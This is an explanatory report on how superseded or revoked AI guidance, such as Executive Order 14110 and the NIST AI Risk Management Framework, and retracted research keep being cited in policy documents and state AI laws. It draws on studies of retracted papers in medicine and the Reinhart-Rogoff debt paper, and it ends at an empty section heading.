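# How superseded AI risk guidance keeps being cited in policy decisions

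## What does it mean for AI guidance to be out of date?

Governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers publish documents on how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how much risk to accept and when a model is fit for release. Many of these documents are guidance, in which a public body or expert group recommends how to do something but does not make it legally binding. Guidance goes out of date quickly because its publishers revise it, new governments cancel it, and its tests become inadequate for newer models. Laws, contracts and policy papers often still rely on the older text.

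Relying on superseded guidance can be a mistake, as when an official applies a rule that no longer exists, but it can also be proper. To tell which, a reader has to know what force the document originally had, what has happened to it since, and why.

### Which documents bind anyone

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its terms |
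| Regulation | An agency, under a power that a statute grants | Everyone within its terms, until the agency repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Agency guidance | An agency explaining how it reads the law or what it expects | Nobody outside the agency |
| Technical standard | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Nobody, unless a law or contract names it |
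| Voluntary framework | A public agency or expert group | Nobody, with the same exception |
| Company safety policy | An AI developer | The developer, so far as a law, a contract or its own board holds it to its word |
| Research report | Researchers | Nobody |

The European Union uses "regulation" differently. Its AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, but the European Parliament and the Council of member governments passed it as legislation, and it applies directly in every member state. An American executive order, which fits none of the rows, is the president's instruction to federal agencies. Agencies must carry it out within the law, and it applies to private companies only through powers Congress has already granted.

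A document can influence what people do even if it isn't legally binding. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) wrote a framework on banks' use of AI for its own examiners. Banks that know what examiners will ask have good reason to prepare answers.

### The AI RMF and Executive Order 14110

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. Congress had called for the framework in a 2020 statute. Use of the framework is voluntary. The first part of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes the risks of AI and the characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security, explainability and fairness. The second part divides the work into four functions. "Govern"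 covers an organization's policies and lines of responsibility, and it applies at every stage. The other three apply to particular systems. "Map" establishes where and how a system will run, "measure" tests it, and "manage" deals with the risks that turn up. Each function is divided into smaller items. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a cross-reference between the framework and a separate set of controls, Saxton (2026) counts 72 items in all. The first is to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to AI.

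As of early December 2026, NIST had not replaced version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, although the framework's main web page carried a notice in mid-2026 that a revision was under way. NIST has added to the framework without changing the original text. In July 2024 it issued a "profile" for generative AI, a companion document that applies the framework to one kind of system or setting, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. The pending revision has two different origins. NIST always described the framework as a "living document" that it would update as the technology changed. On July 23, 2025, the White House also published an AI Action Plan that told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

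Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was his main instrument on AI. Its official text is the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden told agencies to develop safety and security standards. He also used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" keep the government informed of their work. *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms*, from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), explains that these are powerful general-purpose models that present significant security risks, for instance by making it easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The order identified such models by a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in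 training above which a model falls under a rule. According to the passage that Data Center Dynamics quoted, the threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Executive Order 14110 was in force for less than fifteen months before President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it as one of 78 entries.

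Revoking Biden's order did not itself cancel what agencies had done under it. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which told officials to review everything that rested on Biden's order. Where they found a conflict with the new policy, agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind the action "as appropriate". The new order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on AI in government, M-24-10 and M-24-18. Anything the reviewers left alone stayed in effect.

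### How a document loses its standing

Supersession is the simplest case, in which a later document covers the same matter and replaces the earlier one. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) notes that in April 2026 the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 superseded SR 11-7, its older guidance on how banks should check their models. Rescission is formal cancellation by the issuing body, with or without a replacement. For executive orders the usual word is revocation, as with Executive Order 14110 on AI.

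Removing guidance from a website does not by itself cancel it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, took its guidance on AI in hiring offline in January 2025. A regulation can also remain law without being enforced. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation on exports of advanced chips, although it had not yet formally repealed it.

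Retraction applies to research, and it means that a publisher or the authors have declared a paper unreliable and nobody should use it as evidence any longer. The best-known AI case was not formally a retraction, because no journal had published the paper. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned a doctoral student's paper which had reported that an AI tool greatly increased the discoveries of materials scientists, and asked the preprint server that hosted it to withdraw it. Anyone who had cited the paper should stop relying on it, just as they would if a journal had retracted it.

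The last way guidance goes out of date is the hardest to notice, because circumstances change while the document stays the same. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, which include attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or a system's unintended actions. NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of the agency's cybersecurity incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, among the key areas for future work. Those guidelines are still formally current, so a reader who checked only for a successor or a cancellation would find neither.

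The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. A document that refers to "AI" may therefore look older than it is, but the change of name alone doesn't affect whether it is current. The lawyer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order covers the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that regulations, contracts and historical documents don't need to be rewritten. Agencies also use both terms. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency last edited the day after the order, has the new term as its title and lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" underneath. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still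 writing "AI" in December.

### Why documents are withdrawn

A document's withdrawal does not show whether its contents were sound. Issuers withdraw documents because the content was wrong, the technology changed, or a new government disagreed with the old one, and these reasons have very different implications for someone who wants to use the evidence in them.

The disowned paper on materials scientists is an example of wrong content. MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data, which leaves the finding unsupported for past years as well as the present.

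Technological change does more limited damage. NIST is revising a 2006 handbook on information security because, according to NIST (2026), the cybersecurity landscape, the regulatory environment and the agency's own guidelines have "changed substantially". The handbook may have been sound advice in 2006, but it has lost some of its claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion still holds after the systems behind it have changed. Similarly, a careful test of a 2023 language model remains good evidence about that model but may be poor evidence about the models on sale now.

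Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 for the third reason. In the opening section of the revoking order, he complained of diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI. Three days later he described the policies he was removing as "barriers to American AI innovation". In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, December 2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". None of these passages includes a finding that the compute threshold identified the wrong models, or that the risks Biden had named were not real.

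How much a withdrawal should lower a reader's confidence in a document's technical claims depends on how much more likely the withdrawal would be if the claims were false than if they were true. Publishers rarely retract sound papers, so a retraction should lower confidence a lot. But suppose an incoming government would cancel its predecessor's order with a probability of 95% whether or not the order's technical claims were correct. The cancellation would then be no evidence for or against those claims, and a reader who thought the 10^26 figure arbitrary in 2024 would have no reason to change their mind.

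A political disagreement can be partly factual. The charge that Biden's order held the industry back is a claim about costs, and it might be true. The evidence for it would be what companies spent on compliance, and revoking the order adds nothing to that evidence. A rule can also be too expensive to keep even when the danger behind it is real, so a government may reasonably drop the rule without refuting the research.

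A single document can also be revised for different kinds of reasons, and the pending revision of the AI RMF is likely to be an example. Some changes may reflect what NIST has learned since 2023, while others will respond to White House requests. If the section on a given harm shrinks or disappears, readers will have to find out why before treating the cut as a correction.

### Mistaken and legitimate citation

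A citation is mistaken when the writer relies on a document for something it can no longer support. A writer who claims in 2026 that Executive Order 14110 requires American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations is wrong about the law, because the order has been revoked. Citing a retracted paper for its finding is a similar mistake about evidence.

Mistaking a document's status can do as much harm as mistaking its content, whether readers treat revoked guidance as current or current guidance as revoked. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organization, keeps a database of national AI policies. According to its June 2026 entry on Executive Order 14179, Trump signed that order on January 20, 2025, and with it revoked Executive Order 14110 "and all actions taken under it". But he signed it on January 23, after Biden's Executive Order 14110 had already been revoked, and the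 agencies' actions under Biden's order were sent for review. The legal notes to the US Code reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* correctly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14148. Trump may have added to the confusion in his December 2025 order by linking the revocation to Executive Order 14179. A reader who trusted the database would conclude that NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024, written in response to Biden's order, was void, but NIST still listed it on its website in mid-2026.

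Many citations to superseded or revoked documents are correct. A historian of the compute threshold has to cite Executive Order 14110. So does an auditor checking whether a developer met its reporting duties in the summer of 2024, because conduct is judged by the rules that applied at the time. Citing version 1.0 of the AI RMF in December 2026 is also correct, since it is still the latest version, though a careful writer would mention that a revision is pending. A writer can still use a technical argument from a document that was revoked for political reasons, provided they present it as an argument and not as a rule in force.

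## How often do policy documents cite discredited research?

Counting mistaken citations requires a clear test of when a document stopped being reliable. Retraction is the closest thing to such a test, so researchers have mostly counted citations of retracted papers. Most of this work is about medicine, and very little is about AI.

### Retracted papers in policy documents

*The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature* (Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel, 2023) found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted papers. The researchers used three databases to find the citations, classified them, and interviewed people who had written policy documents.

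The 2.3% is the share of retracted papers that policy documents cite, about 23 in every 1,000. Those 23 papers might appear in 23 documents or in 2,000, so the figure doesn't measure how likely a given policy document is to cite one.

Malkov and colleagues thought the figure was higher than might be expected, because policy documents cited retracted papers about as often as some benchmarks suggest they cite ordinary research. The figure alone does not show that policy writers ignored retractions, since anyone who cited a paper before its retraction had no warning. Retracted papers may also include more of the kind that policymakers notice, because prominent papers attract more scrutiny.

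The way policy writers used the papers is stronger evidence of a problem. They cited the papers positively twice as often as negatively, and the positive citations often came after the retraction. Policy documents were also more likely to cite papers retracted for errors than papers retracted for other reasons. A paper with serious errors is much less reliable than a plagiarized one, which may still report a true result.

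Malkov and colleagues concluded that some types of policy organization appear better than others at identifying problematic research, and suggested that these organizations may choose and evaluate research more carefully.

### Clinical guidelines

Medicine is the easiest field in which to check individual documents, because clinical guidelines usually list their references and several databases index the guidelines. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines* (2025), Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the references in 20,553 guidelines from 1991 to 2025 with a list of 63,047 retractions. If a guideline cited a paper in the same year the paper was retracted, they assumed the citation came first.

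In the most serious cases, 107 guidelines cited 73 papers a total of 126 times more than five years after the papers' retraction. In addition, 179 guidelines cited 134 papers a total of 204 times within five years after retraction. Some guidelines may be in both groups, so the combined total is at most 286, or 1.4% of the guidelines examined.

Two other numbers in the same abstract are easy to misquote. Besançon and colleagues describe 487 guidelines as citing papers that were "retracted after citation", but the percentages they give for the 179 and the 107 guidelines make sense only if both groups are part of the 487. They also count 398 pairs of a guideline and a paper it cited after the retraction, but the two groups above add up to only 330 references. The abstract does not explain the difference, so the rough scale of the problem is more reliable than any exact total.

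Besançon and colleagues also checked 42 randomly chosen pairs by hand. They found no retraction notice for four, which suggests that about a tenth of the apparent cases could be errors in the data. Only two of the retracted references included any criticism of the paper's methods or conclusions, and no guideline mentioned a retraction. Most used the paper as background or to support a claim or recommendation. Weber-Boer works for Digital Science, the company that supplied the data.

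Scientists rarely mention retractions either. *Continued use of retracted papers* examined how biomedical authors cited 7,813 retracted papers. Of 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the papers in the same way before and after retraction. At that 5.4% rate, a sample of 38 genuine cases would contain no acknowledgments about one time in eight. The hand check therefore can't show that guideline authors are worse than other researchers at acknowledging retractions.

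Retraction does seem to reduce citations. *Continued use of retracted papers* summarizes an earlier comparison of 250 articles over equal periods before and after retraction, in which 240 received fewer citations afterwards. Some of that fall is probably due to age, since most papers are cited less as they get older. Even when retraction reduces citations, it may not make the people who still cite the paper any more careful.

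A search of reference lists also misses retracted research that a guideline relies on indirectly. Guideline panels often use systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question, and meta-analyses, which combine the studies' results into one estimate. If a review includes a trial that a journal later retracts, a guideline can cite the review without citing the retracted trial itself.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced this route. They started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had used the trials' data. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. After adjusting for the fact that many of these meta-analyses came from the same reviews, they estimated that:

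- in 8.4% the combined effect changed direction, for example from benefit to harm;
- in 16.0% the result gained or lost statistical significance;
- in 15.7% the size of the effect changed by more than half.

Meta-analyses with fewer studies were more vulnerable, probably because each study carries more weight. Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted, and found that 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews. Some of these guidelines may still have given good advice, since a panel may have had other evidence for the same recommendation. A citation search can't show whether the panel would have decided differently without the distorted evidence.

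CRESS, a French research center in epidemiology and statistics, reports on a study of 50 systematic reviews in leading general medical journals, each of which included at least one retracted study. Of these reviews, 74% were published before the retraction, so the reviewers could not have known about it.

Reviews are seldom corrected after research they cite is discredited. Avenell and colleagues, quoted in *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?*, tracked a group of trial reports affected by misconduct. Sixty-eight reviews, guidelines and clinical trials had cited the reports by 2016. Avenell and colleagues judged that 13 of the reviews and guidelines would probably change their findings if the affected trials were removed, and they were unsure about another eight. By 2018, only one of the 68 publications, a systematic review, appeared to have been reassessed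 and corrected. Even a perfect check of references on the day of publication would have missed most of these cases, because the problems with the trials became known later.

### The Reinhart and Rogoff debt paper

Papers can also be discredited without being retracted, and the counts above don't include them. The best-known example in economic policy is *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010), which used about 3,700 annual observations from 44 countries over some two hundred years. It found little relationship between government debt and economic growth as long as debt stayed below 90% of gross domestic product (GDP). Above that level, median growth was about one percentage point lower, and the gap in average growth was considerably larger. Advocates of spending cuts, including the US congressman Paul Ryan, used the paper to support their case.

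In April 2013 three economists at the University of Massachusetts published a critique, which later appeared in a journal as Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth*. They had obtained Reinhart and Rogoff's original spreadsheet and found that its averages left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. They also objected to the exclusion of some years of data and to the way Reinhart and Rogoff had weighted countries.

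Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error and published corrected figures in *Errata* (2013). The table compares average annual growth in advanced economies after the Second World War. The original figures and the critics' figures come from Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013).

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Original paper, 2010 | Reinhart and Rogoff's correction | Herndon and colleagues |
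|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 30% to 60% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 60% to 90% | 2.8% | 2.4% to 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 1.0% to 2.0% | 2.2% |

The famous spreadsheet error explains little of the change in the last row. Correcting it raised average growth in the most indebted group only to 0.3%. Most of the remaining increase came from New Zealand, where Reinhart and Rogoff added two missing years of data. The result was 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical series for New Zealand they used. An estimate that depended so heavily on one small country's records from around 1950 was weak support for a worldwide threshold.

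Reinhart and Rogoff still defended their conclusion. They pointed out that they had emphasized the median, which was less affected, and that their critics had also found lower growth at high levels of debt. They had never claimed that growth was normal at 89% and poor at 91%. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, accused the critics of "misrepresentation" and "selective omission". So a policy paper could still properly cite the 2010 article for a modest association between high debt and slow growth if it mentioned the dispute, but not to show that average growth falls below zero when debt passes 90% of GDP.

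The journal did not retract Reinhart and Rogoff's paper. Retraction Watch wrote at the time that the case wasn't a retraction, "at least not yet", and Reinhart and Rogoff issued a correction the following month. Rogoff's Harvard website still lists the article with its original abstract. Yet Social Science Space's *The Risks Of Using Research-Based Evidence In Policymaking* (2023) describes the paper as retracted. The OECD's database entry on Executive Order 14179 contained a similar error, overstating what Trump had cancelled.

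The same article does have useful figures on how long the paper's influence lasted. Its author, Kat Hart, works for Overton, a company that indexes policy documents. By late 2023 Overton had found 320 policy documents from 94 sources in 23 countries that cited the debt paper. Policy writers were still citing it almost a decade after the critique, including the International Monetary Fund in a report on low-carbon policy in the Middle East and Central Asia. Hart found nothing in that report's scholarly references that contradicted the 2010 paper.

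Not all 320 documents were wrong to cite the paper. Some appeared before April 2013, and others may cite the paper to criticize it. Hart suggests searching for documents that cite both the paper and the critique. Anyone who cited both probably knew about the dispute. This search would be a helpful first filter, but someone would still have to read the passages.

Economists often keep citing a paper after a published challenge. *Is economics self-correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025) examined critical comments, based on attempted replications, that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, which had no effect on citations of the original papers even when they identified substantial problems. In a survey, the original researchers and their critics often disagreed about whether the original contribution still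 stood. A count of discredited research therefore depends on who decides that a paper is discredited, though retraction at least provides a uniform standard.

### What is known about AI

*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, a review of withdrawn AI literature, found that 51.1% of the retracted articles had a field citation ratio above 1, meaning that researchers had cited them more than the average paper of the same field and age. The review calls this evidence of continued influence after retraction. But the ratio includes citations from before the retraction, and it covers scholarly papers rather than policy documents.

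The best evidence on what reaches AI policymakers comes from the comments people and organizations submit when a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantive comments from 40 such proceedings at 10 federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and tested its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand.

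Of the 4,451 citations to research articles in the comments, 41.9% were to preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review. The rate in AI policy documents themselves appears similar. Suh and Byrne, whom Tran and colleagues cite, found that it rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. A preprint isn't necessarily weak evidence, and 43.5% of the distinct preprints in the comments later passed peer review. But if a preprint turns out to be wrong, there is often no journal to retract it, as with the paper on materials scientists that MIT disowned. Counting only retractions would therefore miss many of the discredited AI papers that policymakers read.

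Much of the evidence also came from a few organizations. More than half of the commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 54.8% of these self-citations. If one of these organizations kept submitting a report after newer results had superseded it, the report could reach several agencies. Tran and colleagues recorded whether each article had passed peer review by the date of the comment, but they didn't check whether cited guidance was still current or examine how commenters used their sources.

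Some official documents have cited research that never existed. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes how South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. Fabrication is easier to prove than reliance on old guidance because a reader only has to look for the source. Both errors can reach publication when nobody opens the cited document first.

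No published study appears to have counted how often policy texts rely on superseded AI guidance. Rates from medicine are a poor substitute because many citations of revoked orders are legitimate, whereas citing a retracted trial for its finding rarely is. News coverage may also make policy writers more aware of a revoked executive order than of a retracted trial, and they may be even less likely to notice when a technical document is quietly replaced.

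The existing studies show how someone could make such a count. The first step would be to list AI guidance that is no longer current, with the exact date and kind of each change. The list would include Executive Order 14110 and SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's old guidance on banks' models, but not the AI RMF, which is still in its first version.

Exact dates matter more here than in medicine. Besançon and colleagues' rule of excusing every citation from the year of the change would exclude citations of Biden's order from its revocation in January 2025 until the end of that year, a period nearly as long as the order was in force. A grace period of perhaps two or three months would be fairer, since a document may be finished some weeks before it is published.

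The second step would be to collect policy documents published after each change. Overton's index is an obvious place to start. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.6% of the index's roughly 17.5 million documents, or about 1.9 million, cite other policy documents. It also reports that the presence of references varies a great deal by country, language and type of source. A low count for one country might therefore reflect poor indexing rather than careful officials. Researchers would probably have to search laws and contracts separately.

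These references would be harder to extract than references to journal articles, which usually have a unique identifier. Policy writers may refer to "the Biden order" without a number or a link. Tran and colleagues' method can pick up informal references, but before extraction they deleted links to the executive order that a comment was answering, because such links would have biased their results. A study of superseded guidance would have to keep those links.

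The researchers would then have to read a sample of the passages to separate those that mistakenly treat the old document as still in force from those that cite it as history, for a technical argument, or with a note that its status has changed. Two people should classify each passage independently, since a single word may determine whether it cites the document as an argument or as a rule in force. If about 5% of citations were mistaken, a random sample of roughly 460 would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points.

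The results should include the share of superseded documents that policy writers still rely on and the share of policy documents that rely on superseded ones, because the first can be high while the second is tiny. Researchers could also trace a smaller set of citations through intermediate documents, as Xu and colleagues did with systematic reviews. For example, a state agency might never mention Executive Order 14110 but copy a definition from a handbook that does.

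## What happens when a law names a framework that later changes?

When a publisher revises a document cited in a law, the legal effect depends on how the citation is worded. A fixed reference points to one dated edition, which keeps its legal force after a newer one appears. A latest-version reference points to whatever edition is current, so the legal duty changes when the document does. Some laws instead use a generic reference, such as "best practices", that names no document.

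A law that cites a specific version of a framework can keep that version compulsory after it has been superseded. If the law instead refers to the latest version, a company can fall out of compliance without changing anything it does.

### Why lawmakers fix the edition

One reason for a law to cite a dated edition is that people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them. They can obtain that text and know it will stay the same until lawmakers act. The other reason is that legislatures may not freely hand their power to outsiders. Courts in some American states have struck down laws that bind people to whatever an outside body may publish in the future. Adopting an existing text is less of a problem because legislators could read it before they voted.

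US federal agencies must use fixed references when they "incorporate by reference", or make an outside document part of a regulation without reprinting it. The Office of the Federal Register's rules, 1 CFR part 51 (2018), limit each approval to one edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The office used the same words in 1982, and they were still in the rules in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy* (2025). To adopt a newer edition, an agency must amend its own regulation. The section reproduced in eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?* also requires the citation to be "precise" and "complete".

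Part 51 doesn't apply to state legislatures, but state agencies may follow the same practice. One Illinois agency's rule, *Incorporation by Reference* (Illinois General Assembly), adopts outside standards "as of the date specified" and excludes "any later amendments or editions".

The argument for latest-version references is mainly practical. Legislatures are slow, and NIST always intended to update the AI RMF. The objection that these references hand over legislative power is also weaker when a document only gives companies a possible defense, since nobody has to use it.

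### Eye protection and a standard from 1968

Fixed references go out of date unless someone is responsible for updating them, and federal officials recognized this long ago. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (1979) introduced procedures that agencies had to follow to keep their approvals. The office wanted to compile inventories of the material that regulations had incorporated and keep that material up to date.

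The procedures didn't solve the problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required eye protection on construction sites to meet a 1968 edition of a standard from the American National Standards Institute. OSHA did not replace that reference until March 2016. Its new rule listed three dated editions, the most recent from 2010, although the institute had published a newer one in 2015.

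OSHA reduced the harm from this delay by also accepting any device that an employer can show to be at least as effective as one built to a listed edition. The old editions therefore set a minimum level of protection without stopping employers from buying better equipment. This works well for goggles, because a laboratory can measure how well they withstand an impact. It would be much harder to show that one company's procedures for managing AI are at least as effective as another's.

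### How state AI laws refer to frameworks

*Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares five states whose AI laws rely on outside frameworks: Colorado, Texas, Montana, California and New York. None of them tied its law specifically to version 1.0 of the AI RMF.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required businesses that used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, to have a risk management policy. The policy had to be "reasonable considering" the guidance in "the latest version" of the AI RMF, in ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how organizations manage AI), or in another recognized framework.

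The act also contained a safe harbor, which is legal protection for those who follow a named standard or framework. If the state attorney general sued, a company could defend itself by proving that it had found and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance with" both the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Instead of those two, the company could rely on another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or on one that the attorney general had designated.

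The act clearly referred to the latest version of the AI RMF. Its reference to ISO/IEC 42001 was less clear, because the act gave no edition and "the latest version" might apply only to the AI RMF. Elsewhere in the act, legislators cited federal health privacy rules "as both may be amended from time to time". A court could infer that they would have used similar words for the ISO standard if they had meant to include future editions.

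No court will have to decide, because the 2024 act never took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026 (Cooley, 2026), and the governor then signed a replacement on May 14, a few weeks before the new date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), names neither NIST nor ISO and has no safe harbor for following a framework. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, although a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Anyone who still cites Colorado as requiring companies to consider the AI RMF is relying on a superseded law.

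The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), enacted as HB 149, has been in force since January 1, 2026. A company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, or with another recognized framework. Fryc describes the defense as covering the AI RMF, but the statute names only its companion profile of July 2024. Companies that discover a violation through testing or outside feedback can use the defense without following any framework.

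The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), part of SB 212, requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a reasonable policy that "considers guidance and standards in the latest version" of the AI RMF, in an ISO standard or in another recognized framework. The law therefore keeps up with new versions of the AI RMF, but only weakly, because an operator can consider the guidance and then decide against it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law.

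The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) gives the wrong number for the ISO standard, "ISO/IEC 4200". The mistake was in the bill as passed and remains in the state code. A court would probably read the number as 42001, but the error suggests that nobody checked the citation against the standard before the vote.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their own safety frameworks and describe their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This is a generic reference, since it names no particular standard.

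The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle such standards. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

### A worked example

Suppose a company adopted version 1.0 of the AI RMF in 2025 and still follows it when NIST publishes version 2.0. Suppose also that each law in the table is in force and applies to the company.

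| Wording | The company's position after the revision |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference to version 1.0 (hypothetical) | It keeps its protection until lawmakers amend the law, even if version 2.0 corrects a serious gap |
| Colorado, 2024: "in compliance with" the latest version | It loses the main defense at once, and has to argue that version 1.0 qualifies as another recognized framework |
| Texas: most recent generative AI profile | The named document has not changed, but the company needs version 1.0 to count as another recognized framework |
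| Montana: policy "considers" the latest version | It has to consider version 2.0 but may have good reasons not to follow it |
| California and New York: generic reference | Nothing changes immediately, and the company's own published framework still binds it |
| Colorado, 2026: no AI framework named | The revision has no effect under this law |

Colorado's 2024 wording would have caused the most trouble. If a company's system made a discriminatory decision in January, NIST published version 2.0 in March, and the attorney general sued in June, the act would have required the company to show that it "is" in compliance with the latest version. Read literally, this could mean the version current in June, which nobody could have followed in January. A court would probably avoid that unfair result, but legislators could have prevented the dispute by stating which date counts. They could also have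 given companies a year to adopt each new version. None of the three laws that refer to the latest version provides a transition period.

The company would also have struggled to prove that it complied with either version, because the AI RMF sets no threshold for compliance and lets users choose the parts that suit their circumstances. A small revision might make no practical difference to a company's defense, but a reorganization of the framework could force the company to rewrite all its records.

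In Texas, the main uncertainty is whether a superseded edition still counts as "recognized". The company could argue that many organizations continue to use version 1.0, and the state could reply that the publisher has replaced it. The answer matters less than in Colorado, because a company in Texas can avoid a lawsuit by correcting a violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice. If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have corrected, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't.

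In California, developers in effect choose whether their reference to a framework is fixed or follows later revisions. A promise to follow "AI RMF 1.0" stays tied to that edition, while a promise to follow "the current AI RMF" covers every future revision. Either way, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days of any material change. The public can therefore see when and why a developer changes editions, although the law does not require developers to adopt the newer one.

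### When a revision is political

When a law refers to the latest version of a framework, every later revision applies, whatever the reason for it. Legislators in Colorado, Texas and Montana agreed in advance to changes they could not have foreseen, because they passed their laws before the AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to cut diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, from the AI RMF.

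The main purpose of Colorado's 2024 act was to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully. If the act had taken effect and NIST had cut the AI RMF's material on fairness, a company accused of discrimination could have used its compliance with the weaker framework as a defense. NIST might not have made that cut, since the White House did not tell it to drop the subject of harmful bias altogether. But the act had no protection against it, because the latest AI RMF qualified for the safe harbor automatically, while alternative frameworks had to be at least as strict as the act. Texas has no strictness test for NIST's profile either.

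A future administration could also have NIST add recommendations that Texas legislators would have rejected, and companies there would have to follow them to be sure of the safe harbor. Tying the law to version 1.0 would keep out both kinds of political change, but also technical corrections.

A better approach may be to have a state official decide whether each change is acceptable. California and New York do this for reports of serious AI incidents. A state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way for developers to comply if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If the document stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

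This arrangement depends on the office noticing the change. Neither legislature set a deadline for revocation, required regular checks of designated documents, or made clear whether a designation extends to later editions. Until the office acts, a developer that meets the designated document's standards counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. If federal officials weakened their guidance, the weaker standard might satisfy state law for some time. OSHA's long use of the 1968 edition shows that an agency with the power to update a reference can still leave it unchanged for decades.

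Few other states have proposed giving an official this role. Among the bills Fryc reviews, New York's S 1169 would let the attorney general designate qualifying standards, but most do not specify who decides which frameworks count.

### Voluntary frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

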